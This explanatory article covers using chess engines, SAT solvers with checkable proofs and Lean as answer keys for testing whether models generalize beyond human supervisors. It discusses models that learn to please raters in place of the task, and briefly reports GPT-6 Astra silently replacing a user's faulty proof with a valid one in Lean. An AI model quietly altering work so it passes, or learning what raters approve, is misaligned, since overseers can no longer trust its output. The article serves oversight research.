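# Superhuman Narrow Systems as a Source of Labels for Testing AI Generalization Past Human Level

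## What a superhuman label is and why a test would need one

A superhuman narrow system is a program that outperforms every human at one well-defined task and does little or nothing else. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, classified AI systems by performance and range of tasks, and reserved "superhuman" for systems that outperform 100 percent of people. Their narrow examples were Stockfish, a free chess program, AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They placed Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world chess champion in 1997, one level lower.

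Because such a program does its one task better than anyone, it can grade answers that no person could grade unaided. An oracle label is an answer that researchers take from the program and treat as correct when they train or score another model. AI safety researchers can use these labels because of a difficulty in how developers train general-purpose models.

Developers shape language models, the programs behind chatbots, largely through human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more frequent. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) observed that this works well as long as the raters can tell good behavior from bad. They gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where no rater can reliably tell whether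 the code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a similar problem in ordinary labeling, where reliable supervision becomes hard once the data exceed human comprehension.

A model trained on items people can check may do well on all of them for either of two reasons. It may have learned the task itself, in which case it will keep answering correctly on items too hard for people. Or it may have learned what human raters approve, in which case it will answer those harder items with whatever looks right to the raters. The two kinds of model give the same answers wherever the raters judge correctly, so more checking of the same kind cannot tell them apart, and a training method that produces the second kind can fail without anyone noticing.

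*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a partial way around this problem, which is to look for contradictions among a model's answers. If a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. A lower figure shows that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but not which one. This method can find errors, but measuring how often a model is right still requires the correct answers, because a model's answers can be consistent with one another and still be false.

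### Weak supervisors, strong students and the gap between them

Burns and colleagues had a small model supervise a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a much more capable model. They finetuned the small model, called the weak supervisor, on correct labels (finetuning means training an already trained model further on one task). Its predictions on new examples, including the wrong ones, became the training labels for the larger model, called the strong student. They also finetuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels to serve as the upper reference point, called the strong ceiling.

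Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong student model outperforms the weak supervisor whose labels trained it. It is not obvious that this should happen, since training pushes the student to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model acquires most of the relevant ability in pretraining, its initial training on general data, so weak labels only need to bring it out. On standard language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap on the data OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts human preferences, and the chess results were mixed. Two years later, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still described existing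 methods as far from recovering the full capabilities of strong models.

The "gap" in these figures has an exact definition, the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose a weak supervisor answers 60 percent of the test items correctly, its student answers 72 percent correctly, and the ceiling is 80 percent. The student has covered 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.6. PGR would be 1 if the student matched the ceiling, 0 if it copied its supervisor perfectly, and negative if it did worse than its supervisor.

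PGR is unstable when the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling is small, because that gap is its denominator. If the ceiling in the example were 62 percent, a one-point change in the student's score would change PGR by 0.5. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, met an extreme case when it repeated the experiment with open models, using a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with eight billion. On four datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 out of 1. The group dropped those datasets because there was almost no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 of the others.

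Every term in the formula also depends on correct labels, which are needed to score the three models and to train the ceiling. Burns and colleagues concede in a footnote that no such labels will be available for tasks that superhuman models solve and people cannot evaluate, and that they used correct labels for scientific purposes. EleutherAI concluded from its own uneven results that even if a model happens to generalize in the desired direction, somebody must verify this against a signal more reliable than naive human supervision. Superhuman narrow systems are one possible source of such a signal.

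Easy-to-hard generalization concerns a different shortfall in the labels. A weak supervisor labels everything and gets some of it wrong. In the easy-to-hard case the labels are right, but they cover only the easy part of the task, and a model generalizes if, after training on easy, reliably labeled items alone, it answers hard items correctly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on high-school science questions, for instance, and tested them on college questions. Their measure, the supervision gap recovered, resembles PGR:

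SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three quantities are scores on hard items, measured after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and without training. Across four question sets, the result was usually between 70 and 100 percent, although performance may begin to drop once the distance between training and test items is large enough.

The two measures have different starting points, so they can give very different results. Suppose the strong model in the earlier example would have answered 70 percent of the items correctly with no task-specific training. Its PGR is still 0.6, but the weak labels have added only 2 of a possible 10 percentage points to its untrained score. Hase and colleagues chose the untrained model as their baseline because they had seen untrained strong models greatly outperform trained weak ones.

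*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that plain training on easy tasks often fails to carry over to hard ones. It proposes training an evaluator on the easy tasks and using it to choose among candidate answers to the hard ones. The disagreement with Hase and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they report a share of what training on hard data would have achieved, and a model can recover most of that and still get many hard questions wrong.

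A more serious limit for testing generalization past human level is that people can already answer the hard questions in these studies. Hase and colleagues grade their questions by school year, expert rating, number of reasoning steps and similar measures, and Burns and colleagues order chess puzzles by rating. Grading questions this way works only because somebody knew the answers, so a model that moves from high-school to college questions has surpassed many people but not those who wrote the answer key.

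### Items people can solve, check, or neither

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) separates tasks by whether a person can perform them, can only judge the results, or can do neither. A person can perform some tasks, such as saying what a photograph shows. The paper's example of a task that a person cannot perform but can judge is a simulated robot doing a backflip. In the hardest tasks, a person cannot judge the result because the behavior is too hard to follow or the flaw in an answer is too subtle to spot. The paper compares performing and judging to P and NP, two classes from the theory of computation that roughly cover problems whose answers a computer can find quickly and problems whose answers it can check quickly.

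Items that people can solve need no machine labels, because a careful annotator can supply them. Items that people can only check are nearly as convenient. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. A researcher testing whether a model solves sudoku faster than people do can check its solutions directly. But checking can take as much work as solving, or more. Wei notes that verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, while verifying its benefits would take years.

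Only items that people can neither solve nor check lie fully past human judgment. One example is the best move in a complicated Go position. Irving and colleagues write that if AlphaZero shows its move, nobody can judge the move's quality without being roughly as strong as AlphaZero. Such items often occur within activities that are otherwise easy to grade. Fluri and colleagues note that people can see at once who won a chess game but cannot establish whether a particular move in it was correct.

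People can check more when they have help. In the Go case, one copy of AlphaZero could answer the move, another copy could answer that, and so on to the end of the game, when a novice can count the score. Wei notes a simpler kind of help, which is prepared beforehand. With an answer key, for example, a competition mathematics answer is trivial to mark. An oracle label serves as the answer key for items where no person could write one.

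An item that is hard for people is useful only if the model under test has some chance of getting it right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, describes a similar constraint on task difficulty in experiments on debate between AI systems. Ordinary RLHF can handle a task that is too simple, and training never gets going on a task that is too complex for current models. In a test with oracle labels, the corresponding failure shows up in PGR, because there is no performance gap to recover if the strong ceiling does no better than the weak supervisor.

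### Four sources of labels

An exact table is the simplest source of superhuman labels. A chess tablebase gives the exact result of every position with few enough pieces, worked out backward from the final positions, so looking up a position replaces judging who stands better. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* counts 423,836,835,667,331 legal positions with seven pieces, stored in 18.4 terabytes. In one of them, the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn) before its opponent makes a winning capture, which suggests how far the table goes beyond human analysis. Lichess has since reported a partial eight-piece table that covers about half of the eight-piece endings in practical games. Tablebases are still far from covering the positions that interest players most, which have twenty or thirty pieces.

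Some solvers supply evidence with their answers. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and determines whether any assignment of values makes it true. If one does, the solver returns it, and anyone can check it by substituting the values into the formula. If none does, many solvers can write out a proof that a much simpler program checks line by line. Evidence that a simple, separate procedure can check is a certificate, and with one the researcher doesn't have to trust the solver. An answer without a certificate is a verdict.

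Here, an engine is a program that plays a board game and scores positions by searching ahead and evaluating what it finds. Strong engines are attractive as a source of labels because they cover the whole of chess or Go, including positions that no table holds, but their scores come without proof and can be wrong. Fluri and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine, occasionally gave very different scores to a position and its mirror image. AlphaFold also returns a predicted structure without a proof, but a laboratory can check it by measuring the protein.

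Simulators of the physical world use equations to calculate things like the airflow over a wing or tomorrow's weather, step by step and far beyond what anyone could do by hand. Their labels can be wrong even when the program solves the equations correctly, because the equations only approximate the world. Chess tables do not have this problem because they use the exact rules of the game.

### How an engine reaches a score, and what a rating measures

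Chess and Go experiments use engines more than any other source of labels. An engine scores a position using a search and an evaluation function. The evaluation function, which in Stockfish is a small neural network, turns a position into a number. The search runs through one player's moves, the opponent's replies, and so on to a certain depth, counted in half-moves. It then applies the evaluation function to the positions at the end and works backward, assuming that each side chooses what is best for it.

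A complete search of this kind soon becomes impossible. According to Stockfish's documentation, even a program that evaluates millions of positions a second would get no further than depth 8 or perhaps 10, and finding a checkmate in five moves takes depth 9. Engines search deeper by discarding moves that look poor and by following checks and other important lines beyond the nominal depth. At high depths, Stockfish 15.1 considers about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves usually available at each half-move. Sometimes a discarded line contains a short forced mate, which the engine then misses at depths where a complete search would have found it.

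In current versions of Stockfish, a score of +1.0 means a 50 percent probability of winning, and 0.0 means equal chances of winning and losing, with a draw almost certain. The developers fitted these probabilities to games that Stockfish played against itself at a minute a side plus a fraction of a second per move. The score is therefore a forecast of how two equal engines would fare at a given speed, whereas under perfect play the position is won, drawn or lost. A researcher who turns scores into labels has to decide whether +0.6 counts as a win, and the label also depends on the engine's version and thinking time.

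Strength has its own scale, the Elo rating. The difference *d* between two players' ratings predicts the expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Under the Elo formula, equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A lead of 200 rating points raises the expected score to about 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to about 0.91. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating needs a reference player, and ratings from separate pools of opponents are hard to compare. Frequent draws make rating differences smaller at the top of the scale. The Stockfish documentation calls a match of 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws a convincing victory, yet by the formula it amounts to a lead of only about 60 points.

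A rating also averages over whole games, so an engine with a very high rating can still give a bad answer in a particular position. Nor is a rating a measure of how far an engine is above people. Some rating lists put Stockfish 15.1 above 4000, but those lists rank engines against other engines. Stockfish's developers explain that to place it on the human scale, a person would have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins.

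## The case for scoring answers with superhuman systems

Burns and colleagues accepted that correct answers would be unavailable once models surpassed the people grading them, but in a few domains superhuman narrow systems can still provide those answers. A chess engine, for example, can grade moves that no grandmaster could grade reliably. A researcher could therefore use real people as the weak supervisors and use the engine to measure whether the student model surpassed them.

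Pressed to its limit, the case is that nothing else tests the matter directly, because the alternatives extrapolate from results inside the human range. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, compared ways for a weak judge to supervise a stronger model, such as having two models debate in front of the judge. They score a method by how much more the judge believes an agent that argues for the true answer than one that argues for the false answer:

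score = log p(true) − log p(false)

If the judge believes the honest agent with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. Computing the score requires knowing which answer is true, so the experiment used 100 grade-school math problems. In debates, scores were higher when agents were more persuasive, which suggests that debate may keep favoring the truth as models improve. But Sudhir and colleagues warn that this trend is not guaranteed to continue past human level, and that methods which did well in their experiments may work only where correct answers exist. Scoring answers with an engine could test whether the trend holds past human level in at least one domain.

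None of these works makes the whole case. The remarks of Burns and colleagues and of EleutherAI support the need for such labels, but neither proposes superhuman programs as the source. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Game Arena*. They argue that wins and losses grade language models more reliably than votes by people or other models do, but they aim to rank the models and do not test how training generalizes. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed the research design closest to the one described below, but deliberately set games aside.

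### What the labels would add

An oracle lets a researcher identify the items that people get wrong. Suppose strong players pick the better of two moves in 700 of 1,000 test positions. A student that has learned to predict the players' choices will get the same 300 positions wrong, while a student that has learned to pick good moves will get many of them right. Without an answer key better than the players, nobody knows which positions make up the 300. Burns and colleagues had the correct answers for their language tasks, so they could identify the supervisors' errors, and they found that larger students repeated fewer of them than smaller students did.

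An engine can also label positions that nobody has seen before. Fixed question sets become less useful as scores approach the maximum and test questions leak into training data. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues cite both problems as reasons to have language models play each other instead. But a game's result reflects dozens of moves at once, so the team ran Stockfish over the games to find where the weaker models fell behind. Its evaluations showed that the players were roughly level in the opening and that the gap between them grew in the middle of the game.

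A new chess position has no answer in the student's pretraining data. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, but only between players rated 1800 or higher, and those players did not always play the best move.

Researchers can also choose the gap in ability between supervisor and oracle. Chess engines can play at reduced strength, so one program can supply the weak labels at one setting and the answer key at another. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), which used chess to test groups of AI agents, ran Stockfish at 1320 for some opponents and 2200 for others. Sudhir and colleagues had to create their gap artificially, by giving a calculator to the arguing models but not to the judge.

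A weakened engine may be a poor substitute for a weak human, though. Burns and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that students generalize better when their supervisor's errors are hard to imitate, so the kind of error matters as well as the number. Moves by human players of known rating would be a safer source of labels, and records of such games are plentiful.

### The test, step by step

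A full test has three requirements. The labels that train the student must be no better than people can supply. The student must already have more ability in the domain than people do, because the point is to learn whether human labels can draw that ability out. The oracle must stay out of the student's training and appear only when the researcher scores the result. In chess, the test could run like this:

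1. The researcher generates positions with two candidate moves each, and sets some aside as a test set.
2. Strong human players, working without computers, choose a move in every position.
3. One copy of the model trains on the players' choices alone. This is the student, and the researcher settles how long it trains, and every other setting, without consulting the engine.
4. Another copy trains on the engine's labels for the same training positions. This is the strong ceiling.
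5. The engine marks the test set once, for the players, the student, the ceiling and an untrained copy of the model.

The players now take the weak supervisor's place in the PGR formula. If they score 70 percent, the student 78 and the ceiling 90, PGR is 8/20, or 0.4, and the student's entire 8-point gain is above the level of the players who gave the labels. Comparing the student with the untrained copy shows how much of that gain came from the labels.

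The engine's labels need to be kept out of the student's training, because otherwise there would be no supervision problem left to study. Cotra does not use Go for this reason. AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, trained on the wins and losses of its own games, and she thinks that signal is enough, with sufficient training, to bring out everything the program could do. She accepts the same condition for human experts. When a commenter on her post asked that they be "completely and totally absent from the training process" in experiments of the kind she proposed, she agreed and said she should have stressed this more.

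Correct labels can also influence results through researchers' decisions. Burns and colleagues tried stopping a student's training at the point where it scored best on correct labels. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the ChatGPT preference data and by 15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. They call this cheating and do not count it as a valid method. They also disclose that they scored students against correct labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that work. A chess test would need a similar safeguard, since researchers who can easily score answers will be tempted to do it often.

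### Finding a student that is strong enough

Of the three requirements, the student's ability is the hardest to satisfy. The ceiling copy cannot show whether the student already has that ability, because training on engine labels can teach new chess skill as well as bring out existing skill. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a model from Llama, Meta's family of open language models, reached an estimated rating of 2630 after chess training, above about 90 percent of grandmasters. Much of that strength presumably came from the training. How well a model plays before special training is a better sign of latent ability, and general language models without such training still play worse than the best people.

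Language models were very weak at chess until recently. Of the models that *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested, only OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, outplayed the average chess.com user, whose rating is about 611. Magnus Carlsen, the site's highest-rated player, stood at 2839. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found very large differences between models available in February 2026. Their setup gives the model the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and a model loses if it fails four times in a row to produce a legal move. Google's Gemini 3 models almost never needed a second attempt. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five retries in a typical game, mostly late in the game, and a common error was leaving their own king in check.

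In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished about level over 20 games with a Stockfish limited to 2200 Elo, choosing each move from a list of candidates drawn from the engine's top 20 moves. Most of the other models, with the same help, ended in lost positions against a Stockfish limited to 1320.

The most useful comparison puts models and people on one scale. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen of Princeton built QUEEN, which joins a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero to a language model. The network reads the position, and the language model writes a move and the reasons for it. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) compares QUEEN's estimated rating with those of two general models and with the median grandmaster's rating for blitz, a fast form of chess, on the website Lichess. Novaknown's report *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess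 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) also gives the paper's separate ratings for the two halves of QUEEN.

| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| QUEEN's chess network alone | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster (Lichess blitz) | 2730 |
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| QUEEN's language model without the network | 514 |

The Elo formula predicts that Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about one point in 22 games against the median grandmaster. If grandmasters supplied the labels, the student would be weaker than its supervisors, and the experiment would measure how well it learns from stronger players. A model that is strong in one game may also be weak in another. In tests by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was the best chess player but lost money at poker, a game where specialized programs have already beaten top professionals.

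Researchers could train a superhuman game-playing network on human players' choices, but people couldn't instruct or question it in language, and if it had learned from self-play, it may never have seen a human move before then. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, which would make it easy for them to learn to copy a supervisor's mistakes. A self-taught Go network has had no chance to learn what mistakes people make, so its resistance to human mistakes would be weak evidence about a language model's.

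QUEEN combines a language model with a game-playing network. The complete system rates 290 points below the network alone, which by the rating formula means an expected score of about 0.16 against it. This suggests that the language model puts only part of the network's strength into its moves. A system like this might make a suitable student if its language model had not already learned from engine labels and a different engine did the scoring, since two programs built on the same network could share its errors. But the QUEEN paper aims to produce a strong player that explains its moves, and it does not test what human-level labels would draw out of the system.

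No published study appears to meet all three requirements yet. Burns and colleagues use chess puzzles with known correct answers, but their weak labels come from a small model, and there is no evidence that the student's latent chess ability exceeded that of strong players. Sudhir and colleagues train no student and use only school arithmetic. Experiments on whether people can judge advice from stronger chess players address a related question. A student with latent chess ability above that of strong players may exist soon, given how much language models have improved at chess within a year, though the rate of improvement is hard to state exactly because different studies use different rating scales.

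### An engine in the expert's place

Until then, researchers can settle for a student that is better than the people who provide its labels, though not better than everyone. Cotra proposed work of this kind in 2021. She called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it could outdo some large group of people, such as paid crowdworkers, at a particular task, which is a much lower bar than the one for a superhuman narrow system. Her example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. She thought it had learned enough about illness to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but that by default it wrote like a random internet user. She wanted researchers to practice closing the gap between what the model could do and what people could get it to do.

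The method she suggested became known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. The model itself might provide the help, for instance through debate or by assisting with evaluation. The experts' judgments are used only to check whether the help worked. One commenter pointed out that researchers can create the less capable group by giving competent people too little time or withholding relevant facts from them.

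In chess, the less capable group could be club players rated around 1500, and the model could be Gemini 3.1 Pro. An engine could replace the grandmasters who mark the results in the original design. It would be cheaper and could mark far more positions. It would also address another commenter's worry about projects that judge their own success entirely by human feedback.

Cotra would probably count this as a marginal case. She wanted "fuzzy" tasks, for which no program can compute an adequate training signal, and wrote that a project counts for less the more obvious its training signal is. Someone who favors engines could reply that a signal kept out of training cannot help the student, so the student faces the same incomplete evidence as it would in a fuzzy task. This reply does not settle whether chess resembles fuzzy tasks closely enough in other respects.

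Sandwiching with human experts stops working when the model becomes better than all of them, because no human can then serve as the top layer. In an appendix, Cotra starts from the assumption that techniques which work for people at several levels of ability, without using any of the experts' knowledge, have a good chance of still working when the model passes the best people. In chess, researchers could use an engine to test this directly. They could see whether the same assistance raises the judgments of players rated 1500 to the level of players rated 2000, and those of players rated 2000 to the level of players rated 2500. They could then give it to grandmasters working with a model stronger than they are, and use the engine to check whether the improvement continued. With human experts as the top layer, a failure at that last stage would go unnoticed.

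## The case for trusting only labels that can be checked

A chess engine can replace grandmasters as the grader of a test only if it judges correctly in positions that grandmasters cannot judge, but nobody can catch its mistakes in those positions. On a stricter view, a superhuman program's answer therefore counts as ground truth only if it comes with a certificate that can be checked, and is otherwise only a claim, however strong the program.

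Some people who work with automated solvers already follow this rule. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) applies it to the solvers behind security software: "A solver answer counts only if a verified checker accepts its certificate." A small project listed on Reservoir, the package registry for the proof language Lean, calls Lean's proof-checking kernel "the only truth oracle". Neither is about testing AI generalization, but the rule is appealing there because researchers could take labels from a buggy solver, or from an AI model that nobody understands, and a wrong answer should still fail the check.

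### A proof small enough to follow

Take a formula with two variables, *a* and *b*, each either true or false, and four conditions, or clauses:

1. *a* or *b*
2. *a* or not *b*
3. not *a* or *b*
4. not *a* or not *b*

Suppose a SAT solver reports that no choice of values satisfies all four. It can support that answer with three more lines:

5. *a*, from lines 1 and 2
6. not *a*, from lines 3 and 4
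7. a contradiction, from lines 5 and 6

Line 5 holds because, if *a* were false, *b* would have to be true by line 1 and false by line 2. Line 6 holds because, if *a* were true, lines 3 and 4 would likewise require *b* to be both true and false. A checker looks up the two lines cited for each new line and confirms that the new line follows from them, without having to find the argument itself. If the solver had written "*b*, from lines 1 and 2", the checker would have stopped there, because lines 1 and 2 both hold when *a* is true and *b* is false.

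Without clause 4, making *a* and *b* both true satisfies the other three clauses. That assignment is the whole certificate, and anyone can confirm it by checking it against each clause.

Satisfiable results stay easy to check at a much larger scale. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) divides the numbers from 1 to 207 into five classes so that no class contains two different numbers together with their sum. The formula has 1,035 variables, 56,334 clauses and more than 10^300 possible assignments, but the solver's answer is five lists of numbers. A program can check that every number appears exactly once and that none of the 10,609 pairs of different numbers with a sum of at most 207 is in the same list as its sum. A person who spent ten seconds on each pair would finish in about 30 hours.

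Those lists show that 207 is possible. They don't show whether 208 is, and proving that it isn't would take a proof of the longer kind. Philipp points out that the answer "optimal" has the same weakness as "unsatisfiable". Anyone can inspect a good solution, but the claim that no better one exists leaves nothing to inspect. A generalization test needs some of these negative answers, because if every formula in it were satisfiable, a student could get full marks by always answering "satisfiable".

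### How solvers record their proofs

A modern SAT solver tries out values until some clause fails, works out which choices caused the failure, and adds a new clause that rules out that combination. It can write each new clause to a file as it goes. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (Baek, Carneiro and Heule, 2021) describes the usual format, DRAT, as a sequence of instructions for adding and deleting clauses. The last instruction adds the empty clause, which no assignment of values can satisfy.

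To check an added clause, a checker usually assumes that the clause is false and follows the forced consequences until it reaches a conflict. In the example, it would assume that *a* is false, so clause 1 would force *b* to be true, which would make clause 2 false. With a DRAT file, the checker must search for the clauses that produce the conflict. A newer format, LRAT, lists them for each step in the order they are used. In LRAT, Philipp refutes the same four clauses in two steps. The first adds *a* as clause 5, citing clauses 1 and 2, and the second adds the empty clause, citing clauses 5, 3 and 4. A separate line for "not *a*" is unnecessary, because once *a* is true, clause 3 forces *b* to be true and clause 4 fails. Both formats also permit steps that do not follow from the earlier clauses but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

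An LRAT checker does no searching, so it can be small enough for people to prove, inside a theorem-proving system, that it accepts only correct proofs. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) uses such a checker as the last of three programs. The solver writes a proof, a fast but unproven tool adds the hints, and the proven checker checks the result against the original formula. The fast tool might turn an incorrect proof into a correct one, which does no harm because only the final check counts. *Happy Ending* (2024) proves that any 30 points in the plane with no three in line contain an empty hexagon. Its solver passed the LRAT proof to a proven checker while still running, which avoided storing large files.

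Competitions between SAT solvers made checkable proofs routine. Baek and colleagues reported in 2021 that the competitions had supported only the DRAT proof format since 2014. Chen (2016), in *Fast Verifying Proofs of Propositional Unsatisfiability via Window Shifting*, notes that the organizers had to check every proof of unsatisfiability, and that in 2016 some proofs could not be checked within the limit of 20,000 seconds, about five and a half hours. Chen's own checker finished almost all of them in that time. When a proof takes too long to check, the solver's answer still has to be taken on trust in practice.

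The proofs can be enormous. *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) describes one of more than 200 terabytes, which took about four years of processor time to verify. That proof concerns how far one can go in dividing the whole numbers into two sets before one set must contain a Pythagorean triple such as 3, 4 and 5. The proof in *Schur Number Five* (2017) takes up over two petabytes compressed, and a checker that had itself been proven correct needed about 36 processor-years to verify it. It shows that every way of sorting the numbers from 1 to 161 into five classes leaves some class containing two numbers (possibly equal) and their sum. The paper concludes that highly trustworthy systems can now validate any SAT result with a reasonable amount of computation.

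Few researchers keep proof files this large. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) reports one solver run of just under 20 minutes that wrote a proof of about two gigabytes. The project checks each proof, publishes a short digital fingerprint of it and deletes the proof itself. *Certified computations on no-three-in-line problems* (2026) likewise regenerates its largest certificates on demand instead of storing them. A skeptic can still repeat the check, but only by rerunning the computation. For one result, the no-three-in-line paper relies on agreement between two solvers of unrelated design. This is stronger evidence than the output of one solver but weaker than a proof, because a mistake in the formula given to both solvers could make both wrong.

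### Solvers and checkers that gave wrong answers

Solvers sometimes give wrong answers. Philipp found defects in clasp, a solver for logic programs, in z3, a widely used solver that also handles arithmetic, and in two solvers for computer arithmetic. All four reported "unsatisfiable" for problems that had a solution. Earlier work had documented dozens of such bugs in z3 alone. In a fifth solver, the proofs were valid, but for a different problem from the one the user had entered.

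Philipp found defects in three checkers too, including drat-trim, which *Certified computations on no-three-in-line problems* uses for some of its certificates. *Verified Certificates via SAT and Computer Algebra Systems* (2025), a study of how large a network can grow before it must contain certain patterns, uses a modified version of drat-trim. That does not make either result wrong, since a defect matters only if a proof triggers it, but a certificate is only as reliable as the program that checks it. Philipp also wrote a checker and deliberately swapped two of its exit commands to see whether formal verification would catch the change. The altered checker passed, even though it printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof, and Philipp then closed the gap.

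Philipp's remedy is two separately written checkers for most proof formats and a published list of everything that still requires trust. The list includes the kernel of the proof assistant Isabelle, the programs that read input files, and people's review of the specifications. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and no person reviewed them. The evaluation is Philipp's own, so outside confirmation would be useful.

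If a checker accepts a bad proof, a false label enters the test. Rejecting a good proof or running out of time only removes an item, but items with long proofs will be removed first, so a student's score on the remaining items may overstate how well it does on the missing ones.

Even a perfect checker only establishes something about the formula it receives. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) lists three things a reader must believe are correct before accepting a mathematical result from a SAT solver: the translation of the conjecture into a formula, the program that does the translation, and the verifier. According to the paper, the first cannot be formally guaranteed. This is a problem whenever a question is posed in ordinary language, as most interesting questions for a model are, but not when a test simply asks whether a given formula is satisfiable,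 which needs no translation.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to follow. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from axioms or from results it has already accepted. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the usual standard for success: the code compiles, adds no axioms of its own, and does not use the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof.

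A proof can meet that standard and still prove the wrong statement. Suppose a test item asks whether *a* − *b* is at least 0 for all integers *a* and *b*. The answer is no, because 2 − 3 = −1. But a careless translator might declare *a* and *b* as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), for which Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. The formal statement is then true and easy to prove, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. A researcher who labels a claim true whenever the kernel accepts a proof will mislabel the original claim. Such mistakes are easier to make with research-level theorems, because their statements depend on long chains of definitions.

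People have to review the problem statements. On the AI formalization leaderboard run by the Lean project, they review each new statement before it joins the benchmark, and a program then verifies the solutions. Reading a statement is usually far easier than judging its proof, so people can have reason to trust the label even when the proof is superhuman.

Bastounis and colleagues examine a second gap, between a Lean proof and the written argument it is supposed to represent. In one example, they gave a faulty proof of a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write that argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors instead. The kernel's approval of the Lean proof is therefore not evidence that the user's argument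 is correct.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in OpenAI's announced proof, from September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written proof uses four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. *Unit* (2026), which presents a proof checker, draws the same lesson and tries to make it easier for readers to compare a formal proof with its text, though it does not present this comparison as a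 test of whether the two match.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no program can answer in every case. This worst-case result does not prevent an expert from checking one short statement, but it affects which labels Lean can supply. A Lean proof of a faithful statement settles the answer when the student's task is to say whether a theorem is true. It does not supply the grade when the task is to grade a proof written in English, which human supervisors can do, though imperfectly.

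### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

In 2026 OpenAI released both certified and uncertified mathematical results. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and formalized the proofs in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes 249 pages on problems open for at least a decade. On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, produced by a model it had not released. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean formalization.

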